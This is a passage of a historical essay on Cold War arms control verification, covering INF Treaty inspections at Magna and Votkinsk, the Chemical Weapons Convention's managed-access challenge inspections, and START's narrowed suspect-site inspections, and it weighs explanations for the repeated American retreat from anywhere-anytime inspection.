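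In public, the administration stood by the lower estimate and added that a hidden force would not matter much. Carlucci repeated Nitze's argument that hidden missiles would soon lose their military value because the Soviets could not test them. Weinberger, now out of office, endorsed the treaty despite his earlier doubts. He told Helms that he did not know whether the Soviets had the extra missiles and that nobody had called the verification perfect. Helms replied that the Soviets would cheat just to stay in practice.

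Halsted, a former spokesman for the arms control agency, had a better answer to Helms in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*. He asked why Moscow would bother hiding SS-20s when it could openly build more SS-25s and aim them at the same targets. Unlike Nitze's argument, this does not depend on American intelligence noticing anything. But it makes the treaty look less valuable, and a critic whose article is in the CIA file used the same fact to ask what good it did to ban the SS-20 at all. The critic also asked what use it was to inspect listed sites diligently if Moscow was cheating somewhere else.

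Halsted was skeptical of inspections too. If inspectors went to a site and found nothing, he wrote, Washington might conclude that the Soviets had moved the evidence. He expected inspections to reassure mostly people who already believed Moscow was complying. Helms would have reacted much as Halsted described, though a visit that found a missile would have convinced everyone of a violation.

The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 17 votes to 2 on March 30. Soviet officials seemed to be reading some of the inspection terms differently, so the full Senate postponed its final debate until the two governments had exchanged notes in May clarifying nine points. Harahan records that the Senate voted 93 to 5 in favor on May 27. The lack of suspect-site inspections was the critics' best argument, but it lost the administration very few votes.

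### "One site, Magna, Utah"

Congress gave the administration more trouble over the inspections that the treaty did allow. On February 9, in the middle of the hearings, Reagan met his senior advisers in the National Security Planning Group to discuss what arms agreements they could reach before his next summit. According to the minutes in the National Security Council's *US Options for Arms Control at the Summit* (1988), Carlucci told the president that he had lately spent "an immense amount of time" in Congress on a single site, the Hercules plant at Magna. He expected "some real problems" with defense contractors when the next treaty, on strategic arms, opened many more plants to inspection.

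Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed. He said the administration had to coordinate with the contractors and Congress before signing another treaty, because members of Congress had criticized it for "not talking to them before we signed". By "them" he could have meant Congress, the contractors or both. Carlucci said some people in Congress wanted the government to choose the plants in advance next time and finish improving their security before it signed anything.

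The concern about Magna was reasonable. According to a Congressional Quarterly article in the CIA file, the plant was building part of the Trident II, the Navy's new submarine-launched missile, which the treaty did not cover.

These minutes are the strongest evidence that a senior official saw contractors as a difficulty. But Carlucci was speaking two months after the signing, about problems he expected in a later treaty, so his remarks do not show that companies had lobbied against the March proposal. If Crowe meant that nobody had talked to the contractors before December, they could hardly have been the main force behind the August decision.

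### Rehearsing for the inspectors

Reagan set up the On-Site Inspection Agency within the Defense Department on January 15, 1988. Its job was to send American teams to Soviet sites and escort Soviet teams at American ones. The FBI chose the agency's deputy director for counterintelligence, one of three deputy directors. The agency would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year, according to early estimates. Leasing aircraft would have cost over $50 million a year, so the Air Force flew the teams instead.

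The first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, had been an Army attaché in Moscow. He started in February with about 40 people in temporary offices and ordered practice inspections at all 31 American sites, beginning on April 7. His operations chief wanted to postpone them because several team leaders were unavailable. Lajoie refused, since the Senate might approve the treaty within weeks.

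American officers played the Soviet inspectors. They spoke Russian throughout, made their requests only to the escorts and usually went over each site twice. The missile companies and the bases both took part, and everyone rehearsed the security precautions. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Yablonski, one of the escorts, told Harahan that it had been in the country's interest to make its mistakes before the real inspectors arrived.

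During the exercises, the American command in Europe also experienced for the first time how much an inspection would disturb its bases. This was more than a year after the March proposal, which supports the complaint that few people had thought about how inspections would affect the American side.

### Soviet inspectors in Utah

Preparing Magna took months. Hercules still made other rocket motors there, so the government and the company had to separate the old Pershing area from the rest of the complex. They enclosed 185 acres with a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, and built a single exit road that every vehicle large enough to carry a Pershing stage had to use. All employees and managers received training on the treaty and security. Lajoie praised the company's cooperation after what Harahan called "a difficult start". Lajoie told the local press that escorts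 would always accompany the inspectors, "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more."

The first 22 Soviet inspectors landed in Salt Lake City on July 2, 1988, and waited until July 5 to begin work, out of respect for the American holiday. They watched the exits around the clock and walked the fence. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week. When one carried something as large as the first stage of a Pershing II, the Soviets measured it, at first with a tape and a fixed rod.

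Some of the feared exposure occurred. Soviet inspectors stood next to rocket motors for missiles that the treaty did not cover and recorded their dimensions. But they did this outside the fence, without seeing how Hercules made the motors. They also chose not to install the X-ray system that the treaty allowed them. Moscow may have wanted to save money, but a government that was using Magna mainly to study American rocket motors would probably have wanted the X-rays.

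Life outside work was friendly and closely supervised. The inspectors spoke to service clubs and at a Unitarian church, and went to sports events, but they had to be driven everywhere by escorts and could not visit private homes. The Soviets flew in a prefabricated building for their data center, which American officials inspected before letting it near the plant. The inspectors later moved into a new $1.6 million apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court. The treaty required Moscow to pay for the complex.

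Soviet teams also visited the companies whose plants had caused alarm in 1987. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* lists early visits to Air Force Plant 19 in California, which had made launchers for the cruise missiles, and to a Martin Marietta plant in Maryland that had made Pershing IA launchers. The teams came only to confirm that this work had stopped.

Neither Harahan's account of the first year at Magna nor Richter's study of all 13 years reports any loss of secrets to the Soviet inspectors, but this is limited evidence that none occurred. Harahan wrote for the inspection agency, the government reviewed his manuscript before publication, and a serious loss would probably have been classified. The Americans also might not have known what an attentive Soviet engineer had learned. And because the treaty kept inspectors out of most of the places the CIA and the Energy Department wanted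 to protect, a good record under its rules cannot show that the March proposal would have been safe.

### Americans at Votkinsk

The Americans had a harder job at Votkinsk, a closed city more than 1,000 kilometers inside the Soviet Union, because the plant was still assembling SS-25s. In *The INF Treaty*, a talk he gave about a year into the inspections, Lajoie explained that the second stage of an SS-25 was within six inches of the size of an SS-20's. The Soviets could in theory have hidden an SS-20 in a sleeve made to look like an SS-25.

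Most of the Americans who lived at the plant gate were civilians from Hughes Technical Services, which had won a $1.8 million contract to run the equipment. They patrolled the perimeter in pairs. Sensors in the ground triggered an alarm whenever a vehicle left, and an infrared device recorded its outline. The inspectors stopped each missile railcar, went inside and measured the canister. Even with a canister open, they could hardly see past the third stage, so Lajoie's agency was negotiating over an instrument that could reach in and measure the second stage.

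The most serious dispute was over a large X-ray machine called CargoScan, which would let the Americans see part of every missile through the walls of its railcar and canister. The Soviets objected to the operating procedures and to storing the images on magnetic tape, and they questioned whether the X-rays were safe. In early March they moved three railcars out of the plant and refused to let the Americans scan them. Secretary of State James Baker complained to Eduard Shevardnadze, and after five days of talks at Votkinsk the two sides agreed on changes that let the machine operate.

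The quarrel must have happened later than 1989, the year Richter gives, and most likely in March 1990, because Harahan reports that the Soviets had still not finished the buildings for the machine in June 1989. The objection to the tapes suggests that Moscow shared the American agencies' worry that an inspector looking for a banned missile would also collect a permanent record of a permitted one.

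The FBI had feared that inspectors would get to know the people around them, and this also happened at Votkinsk. The Soviet Defense Ministry hired young women who had just earned language degrees to work with the mostly male inspectors. At least six marriages followed, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, and some joked that INF stood for "International Nuptial Foundation". The Americans in Votkinsk may have been a greater counterintelligence concern than the Soviets in Utah.

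### What the inspectors could establish

In July and August 1988, American teams carried out 129 inspections and Soviet teams 31 to check the lists of missiles that each side had handed over. Just before the signing, in one of the last disputes in Geneva, a Soviet general had refused to provide a photograph of an SS-20 because, he said, the Americans would never see one outside its canister, according to Gordon's article. Under the treaty, the Soviets took an SS-20 out of its canister, separated its two stages and let the Americans measure and weigh them. When it rained during an inspection at the Kapustin Yar test range, several of Lajoie's inspectors sheltered inside a missile canister.

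By the end of May 1991, the two countries had destroyed every missile they had declared, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors had made more than 630 visits, over 400 of them American. The Soviets blew up most of their SS-20s and destroyed another 72 by launching them. The Americans burned the fuel out of their Pershings and sawed their cruise missiles in half.

The updated Soviet list contained 654 SS-20s, and the Soviets destroyed 654. This total fits the CIA's estimate much better than the Pentagon's, but the inspections could not settle the argument because the Americans had counted missiles only at sites the Soviets had listed. Lajoie acknowledged that the treaty was not "an anyplace, anytime" regime and that he could speak with great certainty only about the listed sites. In his view, satellites and other national technical means were far more crucial because they covered the whole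 Soviet Union.

The strongest evidence against a hidden force comes from the decade after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, when American inspectors kept returning to former bases. Richter mentions no secret stock of SS-20s in all that time and no major problem with the short-notice visits. A few missiles could still have stayed hidden, but several hundred would have needed guards, maintenance crews and paperwork, and it is hard to believe that nobody would have talked. Helms was probably wrong about the SS-20s, although the inspections he criticized could not have proved him wrong.

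The right to inspect expired on May 31, 2001, although Americans stayed at Votkinsk under the later strategic arms treaty. After 2014 the United States and Russia accused each other of breaking the INF Treaty, and neither could send a team to check. Washington left the treaty in August 2019. Anywhere-anytime inspections would have been far more useful in that dispute than visits to old SS-20 bases, but only if the negotiators had made the right to conduct them permanent instead of limiting it to the same 13 years.

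### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

One group of missiles escaped the treaty. Moscow declared and destroyed 239 of its shorter-range SS-23s, but some of its allies also had SS-23s, which came to light after the treaty took effect. East Germany had 24, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had others.

The treaty bound only Washington and Moscow, so it did not cover these missiles. Richter writes that Moscow had wanted a multilateral treaty, which would have obliged West Germany to scrap its Pershing IAs, and that Washington insisted on a bilateral one to keep strategic questions under the superpowers' control. The allied governments later chose to get rid of their SS-23s. East Germany's were gone by November 1991, after German unification, and Bulgaria destroyed the last in October 2002.

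The March proposal would probably not have found these missiles. It allowed searches for intermediate-range missiles, but the SS-23 was a shorter-range missile. Washington would presumably have widened the search once both classes were banned, but the Americans could still have gone only to sites that the Soviet or American government owned or operated, which excluded East German army bases. Bulgaria hosted no declared Soviet missiles, so the proposal did not cover it.

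In June 1987 the Soviets countered with a demand to inspect sites near American missiles in Western Europe, whoever owned the sites. If the Americans had accepted and won the same right in return, they could have asked to inspect East German and Czechoslovak bases near Soviet missiles. They would still have needed a reason to suspect a particular base and the consent of its government.

Even a successful search might not have proved a violation. If Moscow had handed over the SS-23s before it signed the treaty, they were no longer Soviet missiles and it did not have to list them. If it had handed them over afterwards, or secretly kept control of them, its declaration was false. An inspector who found one in an East German shed could not have told which was the case without the transfer papers.

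The case is harder to reconcile with Nitze's claim that the Americans would notice any missile force with trained crews and working bases. The armies of Soviet allies operated the SS-23s, so if Western intelligence missed them, it missed more than missiles in storage. However, SS-23s were much smaller than SS-20s. Soviet forces also kept custody of any nuclear warheads in peacetime, so the allies could not have used the missiles as nuclear weapons without Moscow's permission.

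## The same retreat in the chemical weapons and strategic arms talks

Washington had asked for anywhere-anytime inspection before the missile proposal of March 1987, and after the August retreat it kept asking for it in the talks on chemical weapons and strategic arms. It then backed away in both, which suggests that the August decision was not an accident of one summer. The retreat was slower in these talks, and in the chemical case Washington kept a good deal of its demand.

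### The "open invitation" of April 1984

On April 18, 1984, Vice President George Bush presented a draft ban on chemical weapons to the 40-nation Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. According to the conference's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), he said such a ban was hard to verify because chemical shells look like ordinary shells except at close range, and a factory making chemical weapons looks much like any other chemical plant.

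Each government that signed the ban would need to know that the others had destroyed their declared stocks and factories, which inspectors stationed at those sites could confirm. It would also need to know that nobody had kept undeclared stocks or factories, which Bush called "our most formidable challenge". He proposed an "open invitation", under which each party would open all its military, government-owned and government-controlled facilities to international inspectors at short notice. He acknowledged that this openness "would come at a price" and said the United States would accept it.

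*The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) to the talks as they stood at the end of 1989, describes the inspection terms in the American draft. Article X gave the host 48 hours' notice and no right to refuse, but only a Fact-Finding Panel of five governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, could start such an inspection. Article XI covered every other facility, including private ones, and let the host refuse.

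American lawyers had drawn this line with the Fourth Amendment in mind. Article X was meant for places where a search without the owner's consent would be reasonable. Under Article XI, private owners kept their right to turn inspectors away, so the draft was narrower than "anywhere, anytime" from the start.

### The Soviet complaint about private industry

The distinction between government and private property suited American law, but it affected the two economies differently. *To Ban Chemical Weapons*, a 1984 Soviet text in the Marxists Internet Archive, objected that inspectors could enter practically every plant in socialist countries, because the state owned them, while most American plants were private. It added that non-aligned and Western countries with nationalized industries would have the same problem.

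The Soviet account also describes a press conference in Washington the day after Bush's speech, where a reporter asked a State Department spokesman whether the rule would open every Soviet facility but leave out the factories of a private American chemical company. According to the account, "No coherent answer was given." The account is propaganda, and elsewhere it gives the time limit for access as 24 hours, half the notice period in UNIDIR's guide. But Washington more or less conceded the main point in April 1986, when it extended Article X to any facility, private or public, that supplied goods or services to a government, to avoid discriminating against countries with little private industry.

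A year later the American missile proposal covered only places that a government "owned or operated", a return to the kind of wording that Washington had just corrected in the chemical talks. The chemical amendment did not satisfy Moscow, and as late as 1989 Soviet delegates wanted that treaty to cover all private plants, including those that American companies owned abroad.

In July 1984 the Soviet negotiator, Viktor Issraelyan, told the conference that the American draft had created "major and hopeless tangles which had not existed before", according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes*. The Soviet text also accused Washington of writing a draft that Moscow would have to refuse, so that Congress would pay for new chemical weapons. Bush had told the conference that the United States was preparing for the possibility of producing them if there was no ban. Bush's statement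 shows that a Soviet refusal would have been useful to the administration, as it had been in several earlier disputes, but it is weak evidence that anyone drafted Article X to get one.

### Moscow accepts, and Washington narrows its demand

The Soviets had been accepting more inspection for some years. In a 1979 joint report with the Americans, they accepted the possibility of inspections on request but held that the host could refuse. They agreed in 1982 to routine inspections of the destruction of stockpiles, and in February 1984 to having inspectors present throughout the process. The two sides still disagreed over inspections of undeclared sites.

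In August 1987 Shevardnadze accepted mandatory challenge inspection of chemical sites, one of the offers that, in TIME's account, prompted the American retreat on missiles. The Americans did not change their chemical weapons proposal. In a speech that December, preserved in the CIA file, Nitze rejected anytime, anywhere searches for missiles. A few minutes later he said he was "encouraged" that Moscow had agreed in principle to challenge inspections for chemical weapons "with no right of refusal".

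The two positions can be partly reconciled. Nitze expected testing, training and upkeep to reveal hidden missiles, but stored nerve gas shells need far less of all three. The chemical inspectors would also work for an international organization, not for Moscow. But an inspector looking for nerve gas in an American laboratory would see the same secrets as one looking for an SS-20, and possibly more, since chemical weapons fit into much smaller rooms. Nitze seems to have been aware of this problem, since he listed the protection of unrelated sensitive information among the subjects on which the two governments had agreed to concentrate.

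In 1988 the conference decided that countries should try out inspections on their own territory. Many countries, in both blocs and outside them, did so and reported the results the following year. These national trials tested the routine procedures, mostly at civilian chemical plants, so they showed little about what would happen if a team turned up unexpectedly at a secret military site. Britain went further and practiced challenge inspections at some of its own military establishments.

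For a while it looked as if the original demand might survive. In September 1989, the American ambassador to the conference called the American and Soviet positions on challenge inspection "identical". The two governments had worked out detailed procedures together, drawing on their experience with the INF Treaty.

Then in July 1991 the United States, with Britain, Australia and Japan, proposed a narrower text. A government could still demand an inspection of any site, but the host would have more time before admitting inspectors, could bargain over the boundary of the area to be inspected, and would have the main say over what they saw. Several other delegations thought this gave the host too much control, and the final treaty set firmer limits on the host. With the proposal, Washington abandoned unrestricted access in the one negotiation where it had kept asking for it, nearly four years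 after Moscow had agreed to it.

### How managed access works

These talks produced the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in Paris on January 13, 1993. SIPRI (1997), the Stockholm peace research institute, recorded 162 signatory states by April 15, 1997. The convention came into force on April 29. An organization in The Hague employs the inspectors who carry out challenge inspections under the convention.

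1. A member government names the site and sets out its suspicion, with the information behind it. The organization's Executive Council, which has 41 members, then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only by a three-quarters vote, and only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead.
2. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands.
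3. The request includes a proposed boundary around the site. Within 24 hours of the team's landing the host must accept this boundary or propose a wider one, and within 36 hours of the landing it must bring the team to the site. If the two sides still cannot agree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's version stands. Meanwhile the host has to record the vehicles leaving the site, and the inspectors can watch the exits themselves once they get there.
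4. No later than 108 hours after landing, the inspectors must be inside the boundary that the challenger originally asked for.
5. Inside, the team and the host negotiate over each sensitive place. The host may take away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to whether particular listed substances are present. It may ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all, or in exceptional cases admit only one inspector.
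6. A host that withholds anything must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion by other means.
7. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more. The team's report covers how much access it got as well as what it found.

The fifth step is what the treaty calls managed access. If inspectors want to enter a hall where a company is building a secret aircraft, the host could cover the aircraft with sheets and let one inspector walk along the wall with a sampling kit. The inspector would learn whether there was nerve agent in the hall but very little about the aircraft. The treaty also covers the American negotiators' constitutional problem. A host must allow the greatest degree of access it can, taking into account its constitutional obligations on property rights and searches and seizures.

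The drawback is that the notice period and the 108 hours together allow up to five days between the warning and entry, compared with 48 hours' notice in the American draft of 1984. Five days would be ample time to move a missile on a truck. The delay matters less in a search for chemicals, because production leaves traces in pipes, drains and soil that are hard to remove in a week. Sealed shells could still be taken away by road, so the treaty provides for watching the exits.

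Managed access also depends on inspectors having a specific suspicion. A host can cover an aircraft with a sheet because the inspectors have no reason to look at it. If they were looking for something of that size and shape, the sheet could hide it.

### The American exemption of 1998

Congress narrowed the commitment further in October 1998, when it passed the law implementing the convention in the United States. One section lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The convention lets a host country protect its secrets during an inspection but not keep the inspectors out altogether, so a president who used this provision would violate the treaty even though American law allows it.

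Another section stopped inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. Smithson, in *Still Rudderless* (1999), described the law as "spiked with treaty-weakening exemptions". She supported the convention and thought the United States, which had done so much to bring it about, was setting other members a dreadful example.

Smithson's account of early routine inspections gives some idea of how the Americans behaved as hosts. When one team arrived with the wrong plug adapter, its escorts would not lend it another or let it buy one at a nearby store, because neither would have been approved equipment. At chemical weapons depots, the inspectors wanted to tag enough munitions to check the contents and keep track of the stock. American officials suggested two tags per storage bunker and settled on three. They kept to three even in bunkers with two chemical agents,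 where Smithson thought at least six were needed. The Americans became more helpful on some later visits. The routine inspections were scheduled visits to declared sites, however, with far less at stake than a challenge inspection of a secret one.

By mid-June 1999 the organization had carried out more than 500 inspections in 29 countries, 120 of them at commercial plants. As late as 2024, no government had requested a challenge inspection. Members have accused each other of violations, but they have responded with consultations, requests for clarification and special investigations. So nobody knows whether managed access would work in a challenge inspection if the host were determined to hide something, or whether an American president would refuse one.

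### Strategic arms: from 135 sites to 1,800

The strategic arms talks, known as START, dealt with intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. According to Nitze, the Soviets agreed at the Washington summit in December 1987 that a START treaty would include every kind of inspection in the INF Treaty and, "at least in principle", suspect-site inspections. He said START needed them because it would limit weapons instead of banning them. The administration had argued in August that a total ban made such inspections less necessary, but it could hardly argue this about a treaty that would leave each side with thousands of warheads.

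Washington had agreed with Moscow on the principle of inspecting suspect sites before its own agencies had agreed on the rules. On February 9, 1988, Colin Powell, by then the national security adviser, told Reagan that the American draft on inspections had only "placeholders" where the rules for suspect sites should have been, according to the National Security Council minutes. Powell also told him that the INF Treaty involved 135 sites in the Soviet Union and that START would involve about 1,800.

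William Webster, the director of central intelligence, used slightly different figures, 150 and more than 1,800. He added that under the INF Treaty no permitted missiles would remain to be monitored after the destruction, whereas START would leave 15 to 20 types of weapon. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought START was becoming 50 to 100 times more difficult. Americans would have to go aboard Soviet submarines and let Soviet inspectors aboard theirs, which he called "tough emotionally".

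The INF Treaty allowed 20 short-notice visits a year in its first years, enough to see about one in seven of Powell's 135 sites. To see the same share of 1,800 sites, the Americans would have needed around 267 visits a year. With only 20, a given site would have had about a one percent chance of a visit in any year. The quota that was useful in the first treaty would therefore have been too small in the second, and one large enough to matter would have brought Soviet teams to American plants and bases several times a week.

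The larger number also made cheating easier, because the factories, spare missiles and crews that START allowed could serve as cover for illegal ones. That increased both the value and the drawbacks of suspect-site inspection for the United States. George Shultz told the meeting that the government would have to weigh the intrusiveness it demanded against the effect on American security, and that the issue would be no easier in two years. Reagan said verification was one of the things on which they could not retreat.

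### A right to refuse

The principle survived in public for a few more months. Reagan and Gorbachev's Moscow summit statement, reproduced in the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 310* (1988), listed short-notice inspections of places where either side thought the other might be secretly deploying, producing, storing or repairing strategic arms. The two sides had not yet settled the "agreed upon procedures" that these inspections were to follow.

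In October 1988 another presidential directive committed the United States to insisting on a right to refuse inspections under those procedures. In March 1987 the United States had proposed that refusing an inspection should itself count as a violation.

The source for the directive is *Suspect Site Inspection (SSI) For START* (1990), a memorandum by Martin Faga, director of the National Reconnaissance Office. The office builds and runs American spy satellites, and its existence was still officially secret in 1990. Faga wanted to keep an "unambiguous right of refusal" because some agencies were considering rules without one.

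His reasons were more concrete than anything the agencies are known to have said in 1987. The halls where contractors assembled and tested satellites were often big enough to hold a missile, as were some of the shipping containers. Several of the office's buildings stood next to missile facilities at the launch bases. A Soviet team could therefore have had a legitimate reason to ask to inspect them. A few sites could never be opened, but others could be inspected when no sensitive satellite was there, given enough time and money to prepare.

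Faga would not send even the intelligence staff a detailed list of the sites he wanted exempted, because of the security risk. He offered a briefing instead. The list would also have needed constant revision as satellites and contracts moved. The same problem had ended the plan for secret lists of exempt sites in November 1987.

Where inspections did take place, the office wanted a week to decide whether to accept a request, three weeks to get ready, and a visit of no more than eight hours. It objected to any rule against moving things off the site in the meantime. Faga's staff wrote that such rules worked under the INF Treaty only because everyone knew in advance which sites they applied to. They argued that the four-week delay mattered little because the United States would be watching a suspected Soviet site by satellite and would catch any attempt to empty it.

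That is hard to accept, because if satellites could reliably see a mobile missile leaving a building, the Americans would have had much less need to inspect the building. Faga's better argument was that satellites were the main means of monitoring any arms treaty, and a Soviet inspector who learned how they worked could help his government hide from them. The United States could then lose more knowledge of Soviet forces from an inspection than it gained. Faga's office was best placed to judge this, but it also had the strongest interest in keeping inspectors away. Webster had publicly made a milder version of Faga's argument in 1989.

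An earlier note from the same office, the National Reconnaissance Office's *"Unlisted" Suspect Site Inspection Requests Under START* (1990), covered Soviet requests to visit sites that were not on any agreed list. It called for a yearly limit on requests, and for each one to name a particular building and include some evidence of illegal missile activity. Rodgers, the captain on the office's staff who wrote it, doubted that there would be many requests. If inspectors found nothing, he imagined, critics would say that they "just didn't get there fast enough". A government that asked for an inspection would risk looking foolish without being able to clear the other side. That may be partly why nobody has used the right to ask for one under the chemical convention.

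### What START allowed

Bush, now president, and Gorbachev signed the START treaty in Moscow on July 31, 1991, the same month as the narrower chemical proposal. According to the Office of the Historian, the treaty took effect on December 5, 1994. The State Department's *START Treaty* lists limits of 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads for each side.

Suspect-site inspection was one of twelve kinds of inspection in the treaty. But Thomson (1992), in *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and Its Verification*, a study for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, explains that it applied only to plants suspected of assembling mobile missiles, and only if they were on a list the two governments had agreed on in advance. The list had three plants on each side.

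Inspecting plants that could assemble mobile missiles made some sense, because satellites can count silos but can lose track of a mobile missile once it leaves the factory. The inspectors could confirm that the forbidden items were absent, as the Federation of American Scientists' edition of the treaty documents explains, but they could not follow a lead to an unlisted warehouse.

The procedure resembled an ordinary short-notice visit. Under the State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the inspecting side announced its team at least 16 hours before landing and named the site at a time it had set, between four and 24 hours after arrival. The Federation of American Scientists notes that each side had 15 inspections a year to divide between suspect sites and checks on the other's declared data, so each visit to a suspect site left one fewer for missile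 bases. A government could request a special visit to any other location, but the other side could refuse.

The number of places open to inspectors was also far smaller than participants in the February 1988 meeting had feared, at least on the American side. Shortly before the START inspections began, Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the On-Site Inspection Agency told reporters that Russian teams would visit 38 facilities in the United States. The INF Treaty had covered 31. Some of the new sites were much more sensitive, including submarine bases that had been closed to the press and most American citizens. The agency had spent a couple of years rehearsing there.

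### The three cases side by side

| | Intermediate-range missiles | Chemical weapons | Strategic arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| American demand | Any suspect site a government owned or operated, no refusal, March 1987 | Any government facility, no refusal, April 1984; contractors added in 1986 | Suspect-site inspection, rules not settled |
| Soviet answer | Principle accepted by July 1987, exact terms never tested | Mandatory challenge inspection accepted in August 1987 | Accepted in principle in December 1987, broad inspections proposed in 1989 |
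| American retreat | August 1987 | July 1991, then the 1998 law | October 1988 |
| Known objectors in Washington | CIA, NSA, FBI, Energy Department | Congress in 1998; records for 1991 are thin | National Reconnaissance Office, director of central intelligence |
| What survived | Visits to listed sites only | A right to challenge any site, with managed access | Three listed assembly plants on each side |

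In all three talks, the United States wanted broader access while Moscow was refusing it than it was willing to grant after Moscow agreed. This pattern makes it very hard to explain the August 1987 retreat as a one-time blunder, or to attribute it entirely to the global ban on intermediate-range missiles. START included no such ban, and Washington still asked for a right to refuse inspections.

The chemical talks fit the pattern less neatly, because Moscow's agreement alone evidently did not make the Americans drop their demand. They kept it for almost four years after Shevardnadze accepted it, worked out common procedures with the Soviets, and ended up with a treaty under which inspectors can still demand to go to an undeclared site.

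These three cases are also not independent tests, because many of the same officials and agencies worked on more than one of the drafts, and by 1988 the START negotiators had the INF Treaty as a model. An intelligence agency that had won an exemption in one negotiation had good reason to ask for it in the next.

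## Four explanations of the American reversal

Washington retreated in three separate negotiations, so an explanation of the August 1987 reversal has to cover more than that summer's events. Four explanations are worth testing against the dates and documents.

1. Some of the demand's backers wanted Moscow to refuse it. They would then have had no reason to prepare for Soviet inspectors, and Washington should have retreated once acceptance looked likely, even if nothing else had changed.
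2. Washington meant what it proposed but had not worked out what being inspected would cost. This was the view of Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association. Objections should then have been scarce in March and grown as a treaty came closer.
3. Circumstances changed, because a worldwide ban needed less inspection than a treaty that let each side keep some missiles. Washington should then have dropped only the inspections that the ban made unnecessary, and still welcomed broad access in talks on weapons that nobody planned to ban.
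4. Any inspection thorough enough to verify the treaty would also have exposed too many unrelated secrets. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control in general. Retreats should then occur wherever secrets sit close to the weapons that a treaty limits.

### Who wanted a refusal

TIME reported after the August retreat that some hard-liners, whom it did not name, had seen the demand for challenge inspections as a way to force the Soviets to reject an agreement. The tactic was not new. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman write that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and leave Washington the "moral high ground". They cite a 1988 chapter by the arms control specialist Rose Gottemoeller.

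The most telling document is a CIA memorandum on the chemical weapons talks from late March 1984, quoted in the appendix. It describes an argument over the draft that George Bush presented three weeks later. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted "unimpeded" access to all military or government-owned facilities. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs and the State Department objected that any country could then get into secret American sites unconnected with chemical weapons just by lodging a complaint, and they did not think Washington should make "proposals it cannot itself accept". Bush's draft still opened all government facilities to inspection.

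The memorandum proves that some officials thought the proposal unacceptable, but it doesn't prove that its supporters did. Richard Perle argued in public that the United States would learn more from inspections than the Soviets would, and anyone who believed that could back them in good faith. The Office of the Secretary of Defense had also prepared for one kind of inspection by asking Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons lab, in late 1983 for ways to monitor the gates of a missile factory. Sandia began working on specific designs in 1986 and built a full-scale demonstration site to test the equipment. The negotiators also seem to have wanted the Soviets to respond. One recalls in ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016) that the Americans had tried for years to get the Soviets to move seriously on verification.

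The hope that Moscow would refuse also fails to explain the retreat. By August Moscow had not accepted the exact American clause on suspect sites, so anyone using that clause to block a treaty had reason to keep it. Withdrawing it removed an obstacle to a deal. Reagan approved the withdrawal and, according to TIME, was delighted at the prospect of a deal. The hard-liners' hopes may explain some of the support for the demand in March, but the people who dropped it wanted a treaty.

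### What officials knew about the cost

Mendelsohn wrote in 1987 that the administration had been "slow to appreciate" the unpleasant side effects of extensive inspection, the first being that it would also apply to the United States and its allies. He noted that the press began to report an intense internal debate only as an agreement became "an imminent possibility". Coe and Vaynman, who quote his article, suggest that Washington neglected these side effects because it had little need to study the risks to its own secrets while it expected the Soviets to refuse.

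Some of the work on verification seems to have been unfinished. After Reykjavik, a presidential directive gave the director of central intelligence and Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, a joint assignment on verification. Gates, then acting director, told Frank Carlucci in *NSDD 250 Response* that this part of the answer would "follow at a later date". This is only modest evidence for Mendelsohn's explanation, since agencies are late for many reasons and a study of how to monitor Soviet missiles need not consider Soviet inspectors in America.

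American officials had recognized the problem long before 1987. In 1951 a CIA estimate concluded that the more thorough an inspection was, the less the Soviets could hide, and "the greater would be the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". In 1964 Washington proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with extensive inspection, while its officials decided that inspecting some production plants would not be in the American interest. One of them later told the writer John Newhouse that the idea "was really no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians". The agencies repeated the warning in 1984.

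The issue had also reached the public through newspapers. On March 11, 1987, the day before the American delegation presented its verification terms, the Christian Science Monitor ran a headline about "sanctioned spies" in American weapons plants. Five days later, the Los Angeles Times wrote that the Soviets were "threatening to say yes" to verification.

So officials had known about the drawback in general terms for 36 years, but they do not seem to have assessed it site by site. The intelligence agencies presumably had a say when an interagency group settled the March terms. They may have lost the argument, as they had in 1984, or they may not have fought hard over inspections they never expected to happen. Either possibility would fit a weaker version of Mendelsohn's account.

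Inexperience is a less convincing explanation for why Washington then repeated its mistake. By December 1987 it had just learned what suspect-site inspections would involve, yet it agreed to them in principle for strategic arms and, ten months later, insisted on a right to refuse them.

### Whether a worldwide ban needed less inspection

The dates fit this explanation reasonably well. Gorbachev publicly accepted the ban on July 22, and Reagan approved the narrower American position a month later. But Eduard Shevardnadze offered very strict inspections in the same weeks, so the timing cannot show whether Washington retreated because it had less need for inspectors or because it had become more afraid of them.

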